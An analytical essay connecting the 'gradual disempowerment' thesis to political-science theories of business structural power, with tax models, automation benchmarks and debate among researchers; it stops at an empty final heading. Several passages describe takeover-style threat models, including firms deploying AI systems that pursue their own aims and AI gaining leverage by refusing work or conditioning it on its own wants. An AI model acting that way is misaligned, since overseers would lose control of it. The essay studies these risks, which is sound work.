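# Why states that no longer need their citizens might stop serving them: the gradual disempowerment argument and theories of structural power

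## How governments come to depend on business

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens largely because they need citizens' work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could end this need.

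For half a century, political scientists have asked a similar question about business, namely how much influence firms get simply because governments in market economies need them to invest and hire. *Politics and Markets* (Lindblom, 1977) is a standard statement of the problem, and *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) turned it into a formal model. Kulveit and colleagues cite neither work, so connecting the two literatures is an interpretation. The connection is useful because scholars have had decades to criticize theories of business power and test them against data, whereas nobody has yet observed a state whose workforce AI has replaced.

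*Structural dependence* is a state's need for something that a group controls and can withhold, such as investment or labour. *Structural power* is the influence this dependence gives the group, even if the group never lobbies. The group's *leverage* is the harm it can do to the government by withholding what it supplies. *Instrumental power* is influence gained through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating money or holding office.

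Real cases usually mix instrumental and structural power. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* describes how Tesla came to build a factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people under a Social Democratic premier. To get the factory, which was to open with 12,000 jobs, the state had to arrange to clear 300 hectares of forest, build access roads, supply water in Germany's driest region and move a railway station. Tesla used instrumental power when Elon Musk met the responsible ministers and the company complained in writing about German permit rules. It also had structural power, because other German states wanted the factory too, and Brandenburg's politicians would have known that without any meeting.

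Governments that business has trouble reaching offer a better way to separate the two. Block (1987), in *Revising State Theory*, gives the example of left-wing parties governing in parliamentary democracies outside the United States. Under these governments, few capitalists hold office, business donations are limited and lobbying works less well. Yet with few exceptions they have avoided strong measures against business, and they have usually made significant concessions to it to keep the economy stable. If business had only instrumental power, their policies should have differed more.

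### Lindblom and Block

Lindblom was a Yale political scientist and, with Robert Dahl, a founder of pluralism, the theory that public policy results from continual bargaining among competing interest groups. In *Politics and Markets* he argued that business is not an ordinary interest group. He made the argument more starkly in his 1982 essay *The Market as Prison*, which Ferguson and Rogers include in *The Political Economy*.

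He starts from the division of labour in a market society, where private managers make many of the decisions on which everyone's living standard depends, including what to build, where, with which technology and with how many workers. These decisions are in effect public functions, but a government cannot order a firm to invest as it can order its own officials to do their jobs. It has to induce the firm by leaving or giving it a prospect of profit.

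A reform that lowers expected profit also weakens the inducement to invest. Higher business taxes, pollution controls and car safety requirements all cost firms money, and some firms respond by investing less and hiring fewer people. Lindblom calls this an "automatic punishing recoil". His own town put up with a chemical plant whose fumes smelled bad and irritated the eyes, because the town and state governments feared it would move to another state.

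Lindblom's argument depends on the recoil reaching the officials who decide whether to continue the reform, as well as firms and the unemployed. It reaches them through elections. Voters who lose their jobs or see prosperity decline remove the officials in power, even when corporate executives made the decisions that caused the decline. Officials know this, so they consider what business wants before anyone asks. In a passage that Blokland quotes from the 1977 book, a politician who defers to business "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

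A manager who expects new regulation and shelves a plan to expand has, in Lindblom's terms, punished the public without meaning to. Thousands of managers can do the same in the same month without conspiring, because they all face the same prospects. The 1982 essay contrasts firms, which need no mobilising, with workers. A rail strike can hurt millions of people, but unions can mobilise for one only now and then, and a slow general decline in effort would be hard to notice.

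Michael Walzer, reviewing *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books, stressed that business leaders also threaten poor performance to win subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates. Such a threat is a deliberate political act, so it counts as instrumental power, but it is credible only because the government depends on the firm. Structural and instrumental power are easy to distinguish in theory, though in practice the first often strengthens the second.

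Fred Block, a sociologist working in the Marxist tradition, had reached a similar conclusion in a 1977 essay, which he reprinted in his 1987 book. He asked why states protect capitalism even though capitalists are divided and short-sighted and do not run the government. He answered that "state managers", the people who run the state apparatus, need a reasonable level of economic activity whatever their ideology. In a slump, the state collects less tax and finds it harder to borrow. Public support also falls, which hurts the managers' chances of staying in power. The revenue argument is an important addition to the electoral one because it also applies to dictators who never face voters but still have to pay their armies.

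Block also described how the pressure builds, in a scenario based on several twentieth-century cases, including Salvador Allende's Chile. A reforming government wins an election. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the currency. Wages rise, and firms raise prices to protect their profits. The trade balance worsens and money leaves the country. If the government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, domestic firms lose confidence and stop investing. Unemployment and shortages follow, and the government retreats, loses office or falls to a coup. Block considers plotting unnecessary to this process, though it may well occur, because ordinary commercial caution is enough to paralyse the government.

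One objection is that business often loses political fights. David Vogel's *Why Businessmen Distrust Their State* (1978) quotes a list that the Harvard Business Review writer Theodore Levitt drew up in 1968. The list includes the Sherman Antitrust Act, the ban on child labour, the Wagner Act on union rights, old-age insurance and Medicare. Levitt concluded that "business as a rule fought these programs and lost". Vogel thought the list somewhat exaggerated but largely true. Firms often predicted that such measures would be ruinous, but the American economy kept growing.

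Lindblom's answer was that change is "repressed, not wholly stopped." Firms learn to live with some reforms, and they often exaggerate the harm in advance. Governments also offset the recoil, for example by pairing environmental rules with tax benefits or by guaranteeing loans to the carmaker Chrysler. In 1977 Lindblom even thought that government had been slowly gaining ground on business for decades. Levitt's list also leaves out every reform that no legislator dared to propose. This reply is fair as far as it goes. But if the theory allows for both the victories and the defeats of business, its substantive claim is about how much firms' control over investment holds governments back, and neither Lindblom nor Block supplied a way to work that out.

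### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

Michael Wallerstein took Adam Przeworski's course on the Marxist theory of the state at the University of Chicago in 1974. Frieden and Przeworski write in the *General Introduction* to Wallerstein's selected works that teacher and student both came to think the theory rested on a poor understanding of the capitalist economy. Wallerstein then trained with Chicago's free-market economists.

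In one of the pair's models, a single union covering the whole workforce sets labour's share of output, and competing firms then decide how much to invest. The union expects that a bigger share today would reduce investment and leave workers less to consume later, so it takes less than it could. As long as workers cannot take over the firms and run them, this restraint is in their interest, and it does not depend on anyone tricking or betraying them.

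Przeworski and Wallerstein's 1988 article adds a government. Wage earners and owners of capital divide the economy's income. Owners choose how much to invest and how much to consume, while the government chooses taxes and transfers. In its strictest form, the thesis of structural dependence holds that the government has no real choice, because any gain for wage earners, whether won by bargaining or by voting, "reduces total investment, dollar for dollar". Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2025), in *Class struggle and distribution in the United States*, quote those words as the article's own view. They are better read as a statement of the thesis being tested, because Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that the static version of it is false. Once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private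 investment.

A tax on profits does not lower the rate of return on an investment if firms can deduct the whole investment from their taxable profits in the year they make it. Suppose an investor spends 100 and gets back 110 a year later, a return of 10%. With a 50% tax and this deduction, spending 100 saves the investor 50 in tax (assuming the investor has other profits to set it against), so the real cost is 50. A year later the tax takes half of the 110 and leaves 55. The investor has turned 50 into 55, which is still a 10% return.

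The government in effect becomes a half-partner, paying half the cost and taking half the proceeds. The tax falls on profits that owners take out to spend, and the government can pass that revenue on to wage earners. Without the up-front deduction, a 50% tax on the gain of 10 would cut the investor's return to 5%, and Lindblom's recoil would come back.

The result can fail if the government announces the deductible tax before it takes effect. Suppose the tax starts next year. An investor who spends 100 today has no tax to deduct it from, so the investment costs the full 100. When the 110 arrives, the tax applies and the investor keeps 55, a loss of 45. The project was profitable before the announcement and will be profitable again once the tax is in force, so the investor waits until then.

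For any project that returns 10% in a year, with full deduction, the arithmetic is:

after-tax return = 1.10 × (1 − next year's tax rate) ÷ (1 − this year's tax rate) − 1

If the two tax rates are equal, they cancel out, however high they are. But if investors expect the rate to rise from 50% to 55%, their return falls from 10% to minus 1%. A modest expected increase therefore discourages investment more than a high but stable tax.

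Przeworski and Wallerstein think governments may remain dynamically dependent on business. Even policies that redistribute income without reducing investment once they are in force do reduce it while investors are expecting them. This waiting period is hard to avoid in a democracy, since it can include the election campaign, the drafting of the bill and the vote. The model therefore supports Lindblom's complaint that the economy suffers "simply because we begin to debate or undertake reform". A government could try to legislate by surprise, but investors who have seen it do so once have reason to expect it to do so again.

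The same reasoning applies when capital can leave the country. Tax rates on companies and top earners fell in most rich countries after 1975, and a common explanation was that mobile investors had forced governments to cut them. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that mobility constrains governments further only when investors expect taxes to rise. With stable rates and the right kind of tax, a government can raise substantial revenue from uninvested profits whether capital is mobile or not. Howitt and Sinn (1989), in *Gradual Reforms of Capital Income Taxation*, found that anticipated changes in tax rates can distort decisions more under a consumption-type business tax than under an income tax. The upfront deduction in a consumption-type tax makes the tax harmless when rates are steady, but it also makes investors very sensitive to expected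 rate changes.

### How strong the dependence has been

Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, looked for the effect in data from 16 affluent democracies between 1965 and 1984. If governments depend on investors, they should cut taxes when investment is low. Low business investment did go with lower tax burdens on companies, more so in economic crises, and in hard times it also went with cuts in personal income tax. But the response was relatively small. Swank also found that political context mattered, and concluded that governments have choices and that, for some of them, easing the tax burden on companies may have been part of a policy mix that also served their core supporters.

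Przeworski and Wallerstein had warned against reading too much into evidence of this kind, because we can observe what governments did but not what they could have done. Sixteen governments might all be well within the real limits, or all be right up against them. The warning is sound, but taken to its conclusion it would make the theory untestable. Fiorio and colleagues try to get around this problem by looking at outcomes over long periods. The strong form of the thesis holds that only one split between wages and profits is sustainable, in which case the shares should keep returning to it. In British data from 1892 to 2018, they varied much more than that, and American data from 1948 to 2022 led Fiorio and colleagues to similar doubts. They do accept a weak form, in which profits cannot stay at zero for long and wages cannot stay below subsistence. Hardly anyone disputes this form, and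 it leaves governments a wide range of choices.

They also doubt that the famous collapses of left-wing governments prove much, since Cold War politics influenced cases such as Chile. They cite Daniele Girardi's work on France, where the left won in 1981 and carried out an ambitious pro-labour programme. Girardi, who used newly digitised stock-market data, found no negative effect on total private business investment, which kept moving in line with other industrialised economies through 1983. This counts against Block's scenario, and also against the dynamic version of dependence, because French investors could see the programme coming. One country over three years cannot settle the matter, but together with Swank's figures it suggests that firms' control over investment usually influences policy and seldom dictates it.

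Leverage also depends on which side has alternatives. Lindblom hoped that governments could buy firms' acceptance of public control with assured profits, as the Pentagon seemed to do with its suppliers. In *Business and Bureaucracy*, an essay for Georgetown University's Ethics and Public Policy Center, McNaugher (1980) agreed that arms makers accepted close supervision, but pointed out that many of them had no other customer. These firms needed the government more than it needed any one of them. Companies with civilian buyers could reject the Pentagon's terms, and McNaugher expected that controlling them as closely would cost far more than a guarantee of profits.

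## What states need from citizens, and how AI could replace it

No government has ever been able to do without people, because only people could staff its tax offices, courts and armies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could do this work instead. They presented a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

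Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far any system, including a government or an economy, gives people what they want. Most AI researchers use the word more narrowly, usually to mean that an AI system does what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that today's institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone.

People keep institutions aligned with their interests in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need human labour and thought to function. A government that wants a rich economy and a capable army has a reason to run good schools even if no voter asks for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that implicit alignment may matter more than elections. They also think people underrate it because nobody has seen a state without it. The lack of any such state makes their claim about elections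 hard to test.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI made states less reliant on people, both explicit control and implicit alignment would weaken. This is almost true by definition for implicit alignment, which comes from that reliance. The claim about explicit control needs a further argument, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a similar case in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, after being very rare for about five thousand. Garfinkel used a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from voters and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation made voters less threatening to elites because factories are harder to confiscate and divide than landed estates, and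 factory owners benefit from an educated workforce. It also made revolt more threatening, since city crowds and mass armies are dangerous to ignore. If machines could do the work and also put down protests, elites would lose most of these reasons to share power. Garfinkel said he would bet against democracy in the long run, though he accepted the theory only tentatively because it ignores culture and leaves many historical cases unexplained.

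### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Most governments rely heavily on taxes on what citizens earn by working. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60% for over a century. Carles Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) cites a decline in labour's share from about 64% of national income in the postwar period to 58% from the mid-1980s. On either figure, most income still goes to people who work. They can withhold tax by working less, hiding income or moving abroad, and no tax office could force everyone to pay at once. A government that wants revenue therefore has reasons to educate its people and leave them free enough to be inventive. If AI produced most of the output, the revenue would come from AI profits instead. Spending on schools would no longer pay for itself, and the government would have to worry more about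 keeping AI's owners content, much as officials in Lindblom's account worried about investors.

Governments also need people to guard them. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services, and the staff can refuse orders. An army can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do it, and a police officer can decline to fire on a crowd. Rulers therefore have to be careful how they treat their own forces and the groups they recruit from. Autonomous weapons and robotic police would remove that constraint, provided rulers could control them.

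Citizens outside the security forces supply public order, which they can withhold by protesting or, as a last resort, by rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it early. Boix explains that information matters so much because people join a protest when they expect others to join, and because a dictator cannot tell sincere support from pretence. Better surveillance shows him who his opponents are, so he can arrest a few organisers instead of attacking a crowd, which takes fewer resources and provokes less anger. Boix reports that by 2017 China's surveillance network had 176 million cameras, and the country was starting trials of software that picks out particular voices in phone calls.

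Surveillance and automated force would remove different checks on a government, and surveillance is much more developed. A government with excellent surveillance and human police can find its opponents easily, but it still has to get the police to arrest them.

States also need people to write, interpret and apply laws. A caseworker decides whether someone's situation fits a rule, and a judge decides what an unclear statute means. Officials who think an order is wrong can delay it, read it narrowly or resign. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to draft legislation, interpret it and even decide court cases. That would remove people who might have objected, and it could make the law so complicated that citizens need AI to deal with it. But human officials can also abuse their discretion by taking bribes, and Kulveit and colleagues list less petty corruption among the likely benefits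 of automation. Officials have also carried out terrible orders, so relying on them doesn't guarantee restraint. Still, a government that needs thousands of people to carry out a policy may not find enough who are willing.

All of this assumes that AI can do the work. The Remote Labor Index partly measures whether it can. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude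 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months. But freelance projects are self-contained tasks that end in a finished product, unlike much of what employees do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The index also covers only work that people can do remotely, so it is relevant to the tax base and to office jobs in government, but hardly at all to soldiers and police.

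### Why governments would adopt AI anyway

A democratic government could keep people in these jobs as a safeguard, but Kulveit and colleagues think rivalry between states would discourage this. No higher authority protects states, so each has to maintain its own strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this familiar idea to AI, arguing that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness and that military AI could let one state dominate its rivals. A country that kept human soldiers and planners while its rivals automated might fall behind.

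Political scientists call the lack of an authority above states "anarchy". *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), connects it to domestic politics in a discussion of competitive pressure, technology and the internal structure of states. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad, finds that over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when the international system was less concentrated, and governments promoted adoption more when they worried about foreign competition. This supports the idea that states would adopt AI quickly, but it does not show that they would do so at the expense of their own citizens' influence.

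David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks rivalry between states once worked in citizens' favour. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". On his account, schooling and political rights gave the countries that granted them stronger armies and richer economies. Once machines do the producing and the fighting, a government no longer gains this advantage from treating people well, and a rival that spends less on its citizens may overtake it.

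Governments would also have domestic reasons to replace human staff with AI. AI systems can work around the clock, apply policies consistently and may cost less in the long run. If they obey, they also won't build their own power base or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. A leader may therefore see human officials' discretion as a fault to fix, even though it protects citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people might live well, with less crime and better public services, while their influence over the government shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to meet basic needs. The state might pursue its own survival and treat people as a security risk, or govern by rules no human can follow.

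Lost leverage is enough to explain relative disempowerment but not absolute disempowerment, because a government that no longer needs its citizens might still look after them out of decency or habit, especially if doing so takes few resources. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the burden might grow if AI systems compete with people for land and energy. Duvenaud adds a political reason for governments to act against their citizens. He argues that governments can tolerate road blockades today because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of the population had time to protest, he thinks the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would be losing political power just as they gained the means to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that the trouble would provoke the crackdown. That may be right, but it is a guess about how governments would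 react, and it is less certain than the claim that citizens would lose leverage.

### Whether elections would protect citizens

Boix is more optimistic about rich democracies. He argues that elections help a democracy "re-equilibrate" after an economic shock. When a new technology hurts voters, politicians who fear losing office respond, perhaps with retraining or rules that block the technology. If the response works, social tension falls and people keep accepting democracy. He also notes that none of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person.

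This challenges the step from lost dependence to lost explicit control. If votes are enough, citizens could lose all their economic leverage and still make governments serve them. But Boix says the shock must not be too sudden or too large, and politicians must answer to the public and not to a few rich interests. He doubts that the United States is moving in the right direction on the second condition. The richest 0.01% of households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. The owners of AI could have far more to spend than these households did.

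The success of the twentieth-century welfare state shows how well elections worked when firms also needed voters as workers. It is much less clear how well they would work without that need. Boix himself says that business gained from public spending on health and education because it made workers more productive, and he expects AI firms that hire few people to resist such spending. But he also thinks the most likely outcome is an economy that still needs highly skilled workers, which would leave at least some voters with leverage.

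In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue but votes have less effect. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and other AI systems carry the laws out. Voters and oversight boards cannot follow the details and need still more AI to check them.

A government that loses an election leaves office partly because officials, judges and soldiers would stop obeying it if it stayed. If AI systems held those posts, a losing government would have to leave only if whoever controlled the systems respected the result. Automating the army and the courts may therefore threaten democracy more than a change in the source of tax revenue would.

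Voters could anticipate this and insist on human soldiers and judges while their votes still count. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise such protections but fail to deliver them, because foreign competition will limit their choices. He notes that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. This is a reason to doubt that elections will protect voters, but it doesn't show that they must fail. Boix's mechanism should work best early on, when most voters still have jobs and governments still need them.

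### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, accepts much of the argument about states in his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, agreeing that governments could lose their incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour has no economic value. But he disputes the further claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. If AI systems are aligned in the ordinary sense of doing what their operators want, he expects power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and government officials.

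Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose their positions, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike deals with one another. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

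Duvenaud replies in the interview that owners can lose control of an economy they formally dominate. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive story about how this would happen to the owners of AI. His examples also have a weakness, because aristocrats and kings lost out to people with interests of their own, and an aligned AI would have no such interests to pursue against its owner. The comparison works better if AI is somewhat misaligned, and Davidson already accepts that the danger is greater in that case.

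Davidson builds his own version of the argument. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and firms gain an edge by using AI systems that sometimes pursue aims of their own. People adopt beliefs that justify this, and those who object use AI less and fall behind. He found this version more convincing than he had expected.

The dispute matters less to most citizens than it may seem to, because under either outcome they have lost their leverage over the state and depend on what others want. Davidson also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are selfish and often incompetent. The same loss of leverage limits this argument, since an AI that faithfully serves a head of state may be very bad for everybody else.

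### Resistance along the way

Most of the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe speed up disempowerment. For example, AI companies grow richer, use their money to influence politics and then grow richer still. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out the loops that would slow the process down. People act on what they believe about AI, as depositors do when a rumour starts a bank run, and they organise. He mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that fear of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

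Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and act together. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI would help governments suppress revolt. Jedlička is right that this answer is brief for such an important question. But his examples also suggest that resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. His critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that the transition would be smooth, but less reason to think that citizens would keep their influence if it were ever complete.

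Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social insurance, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people hear about it. This counts against the claim that disempowerment would be global, unless competition pushes the more cautious countries to follow the others. Jedlička does not rule disempowerment out. He thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

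## The same reasoning applied to citizens

Lindblom, Block, and Przeworski and Wallerstein asked how much influence investors gain from governments' need for private investment. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to citizens, arguing that people will lose much of their influence if governments no longer depend on their work, taxes and cooperation.

This inversion requires an extra premise. Even if a government's need for a group always gives the group influence, the group may keep some influence after the need ends, because influence has other sources. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. It follows only that citizens would lose the part of their influence that came from the state's need for them. Kulveit and colleagues think that part is large, but the theories of business power don't settle whether they are right.

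An appendix to "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025) describes politicians who favour economically powerful groups to keep their constituencies prosperous. This is close to Lindblom's account of business, which the paper does not cite.

### A bargain over revenue

A paper that Przeworski and Wallerstein cite in their 1988 article helps connect the two cases, because its reasoning applies to anyone who pays tax. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) considered a government that wants revenue from citizens who own taxable assets. The government may do better by bargaining than by simply demanding the money, because citizens become more willing to pay when it defers to their policy preferences. Citizens whose assets are more mobile may get better terms, so a merchant who can send money abroad may be in a stronger position than a farmer whose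 wealth is in land.

The rise of parliaments in Western Europe inspired Bates and Lien's model, but they did not conclude that bargaining benefits everyone. They wanted to identify which parts of the private sector gain control over policy when a government needs money, and they thought the answer helped explain both the origins and the limits of democracy.

For most citizens, the main taxable asset is their ability to work. An invented example shows what happens to their bargaining position as AI replaces them at work. Suppose a government raises 100 in revenue, 60 of which depends on people's work. By working less, hiding income or emigrating, discontented citizens can cost the government a tenth of that 60, or 6. If a concession costing 4 would prevent this, even a government that cares only about money should grant it.

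Now suppose AI takes over some of the work, and taxes on AI profits replace the lost revenue exactly. When the work-based part has fallen to 50, citizens can still cost the government 5, so the concession is worth granting. At 40, the threat and the concession both cost 4. Below 40, the government saves money by refusing. In general, a concession pays for itself only if

work-based revenue × share that citizens can withhold > cost of the concession

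In this example, the government stops gaining from the concession before full automation, when two-thirds of the original work-based revenue is still coming in. Cheaper concessions would last longer, since one costing 1 is worth granting until work-based revenue falls to 10. Concessions to people who can leave easily would also last longer. If citizens could withhold a fifth of the revenue instead of a tenth, the concession costing 4 would remain worthwhile until work-based revenue fell to 20.

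The calculation depends on how much revenue work brings in, and work's share of total revenue can be misleading. If AI added 200 in new revenue while work still brought in 60, work's share would fall from 60% to 20%, but citizens could still cost the government 6. A richer government might care less about losing 6, but it would also care less about spending 4. Citizens' bargaining position worsens if work brings in less money or if concessions become more expensive, for instance because AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

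Real tax systems make the starting figure of 60 plausible. In the rich countries of the OECD, personal income taxes and social security contributions together bring in about half of tax revenue. Some income tax falls on investment income, but wages also fund much of the spending subject to sales taxes. Labour's share of American income is near 60%, so a large fall in wages would reduce revenue from taxes on both income and spending.

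Higher taxes on the remaining workers could not make up for such a fall indefinitely. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, an illustrative value, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. Governments normally collect far less than the ceiling, so they could raise rates somewhat at first, but as labour's share approaches zero, no rate would raise enough revenue.

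So far, the employment data show at most an early stage of this process. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Young people pay a small share of income tax, so this gap should have little immediate effect on revenue. It would matter much more if it persisted as they grew older or spread to experienced workers.

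### Where citizens differ from firms

A firm that expects lower profits cuts its investment without consulting other firms. Workers can also act individually, by turning down overtime when taxes rise or moving to a country with better pay. But these decisions depend on what they personally get from working, so they give a government reason to avoid very high taxes but much less reason to avoid censorship, since few people would earn less if the police closed a newspaper.

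To defend rights of that sort, citizens usually have to threaten a strike, a mass protest or a revolt. These need organisers and many people taking risks at the same time, so much of citizens' leverage has never been as automatic as that of business. Citizens therefore have less automatic power to lose, but the power they do have is easier to destroy, because a government that can stop people from organising may get its way even while it still needs their work.

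Business could lose some power too. In Lindblom's account, officials fear an investment slump largely because voters will blame them for it. If elections no longer threatened officials, they could worry less about unemployment, and therefore about business confidence. Business would keep the other source of power Block describes, because even a dictator needs revenue and credit. But AI companies would not necessarily keep all the structural power that business has now and gain the citizens' share as well.

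Studies of business also suggest caution about the size of the effect. Swank found that governments responded only modestly to low investment, and Girardi found no investment strike against the French left after 1981. If dependence on business affects policy only moderately, dependence on citizens might too. However, all of these governments still needed private investment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a government would do once it could manage without a group.

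### Who would gain leverage

The owners of AI are the obvious candidates to gain influence. In the revenue example, suppose that work-based revenue has fallen from 60 to 20 and that AI companies pay the missing 40. If the companies could move a quarter of their taxable business abroad, the government could lose 10 in revenue from them but only 2 from citizens. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, it should then care more about what AI companies want than about what citizens want.

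But this depends on how easily the companies can leave. They can easily move software and profits abroad, but not data centres, power stations and cooling systems. A government that controls the data centres on its territory could seize them, or threaten to. If it could also run them without the owners' help, the owners would have little left to withhold, and leverage would pass to whichever officials controlled the AI. If those officials also commanded AI soldiers, they would not need investors or voters.

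Governments would depend on AI systems for almost everything, but this would give the systems no leverage if they always obeyed, because they could not withhold their work. A government may depend completely on its power stations without having to bargain with them. AI systems would have structural power only if they could refuse to work, or make their work conditional on something they wanted, which would mean that they were not fully under human control.

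AI systems could also have influence through information. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats people, the state, enterprises and AI as four holders of power, and focuses especially on information. If AI systems select what citizens see before public institutions notice that a story is spreading, the government has to react to opinions the systems have already helped to form. The systems would not need to withhold anything to have this effect. It may strengthen the companies or officials who design the selection more than the systems themselves.

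Jan Kulveit makes a related point in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a follow-up post that he says gives his own view, not his coauthors'. Some AI researchers had told him that future aligned AI would solve the problem. He answers that a very capable AI is unlikely to run in an ordinary person's garage and represent that person faithfully. A powerful company or a government will probably have built it, and the process of building it will determine whom it serves. This is compatible with Davidson's expectation that a few people would keep control, and it explains why their control would not reassure everyone else.

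### Whether redistribution would be enough

If AI makes a country much richer, its government could tax the gains and pay citizens an income. The static result of Przeworski and Wallerstein's 1988 model suggests this is economically possible. If that result carries over to AI, a government could tax the profits that AI owners spend on themselves without discouraging them from building more data centres.

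A tax that lets firms deduct all their investment raises nothing from a company that reinvests all its profits. During a long AI building boom, the owners could become very rich on paper while paying little tax, and citizens might need the revenue before the owners started spending their wealth. A government could use other taxes in the meantime, but those might discourage investment.

The larger gap is political, because the 1988 result concerns what a government can do to help wage earners if it wants to, but does not explain why it would keep wanting to once it no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that redistribution moves the burden of protecting people off the economy and onto the state, and that AI would also weaken people's influence over the state.

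Kulveit's post describes how this happens in conversation. When he says that automation will reduce people's economic power, people answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he asks why the state would keep doing so, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will make it. When he points out that AI will also shape culture, they look to the economy or the government again. He calls this a "shell game", after the trick in which the pea is always under another cup. He says each reply is reasonable by itself, but all of them overlook that the economy, the state and culture are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

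*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives a reply of this kind to the objection that its proposals would speed up disempowerment. It suggests concentrating redistribution on people who lose their jobs to automation, and for other forms of disempowerment it relies on politics: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Humans may keep the formal right to vote, but the dispute is about whether votes will still control governments.

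The shell-game complaint holds only if the same cause would weaken all the safeguards together. People often protect something important with several imperfect safeguards, and using courts to protect elections and elections to protect courts is not circular. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a shared cause, but the safeguards could still weaken at different speeds. If AI took over most office work decades before it could replace police officers, voters would have time to act while the state still needed people to enforce its decisions.

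Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which capable researchers follow the argument and then turn to a more familiar question, such as whether machines could ever replace massage therapists. He suspects that careers, funding and the interests of AI companies encourage this. One commenter, who works on technical alignment and had not read the original paper, admitted that his impulse was to dismiss such concerns because he had no idea what to do about them. These reactions may explain why the argument has received less attention than Kulveit thinks it deserves, but they are not evidence that it is correct, since people also turn away from bad arguments.

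### Taxing AI early

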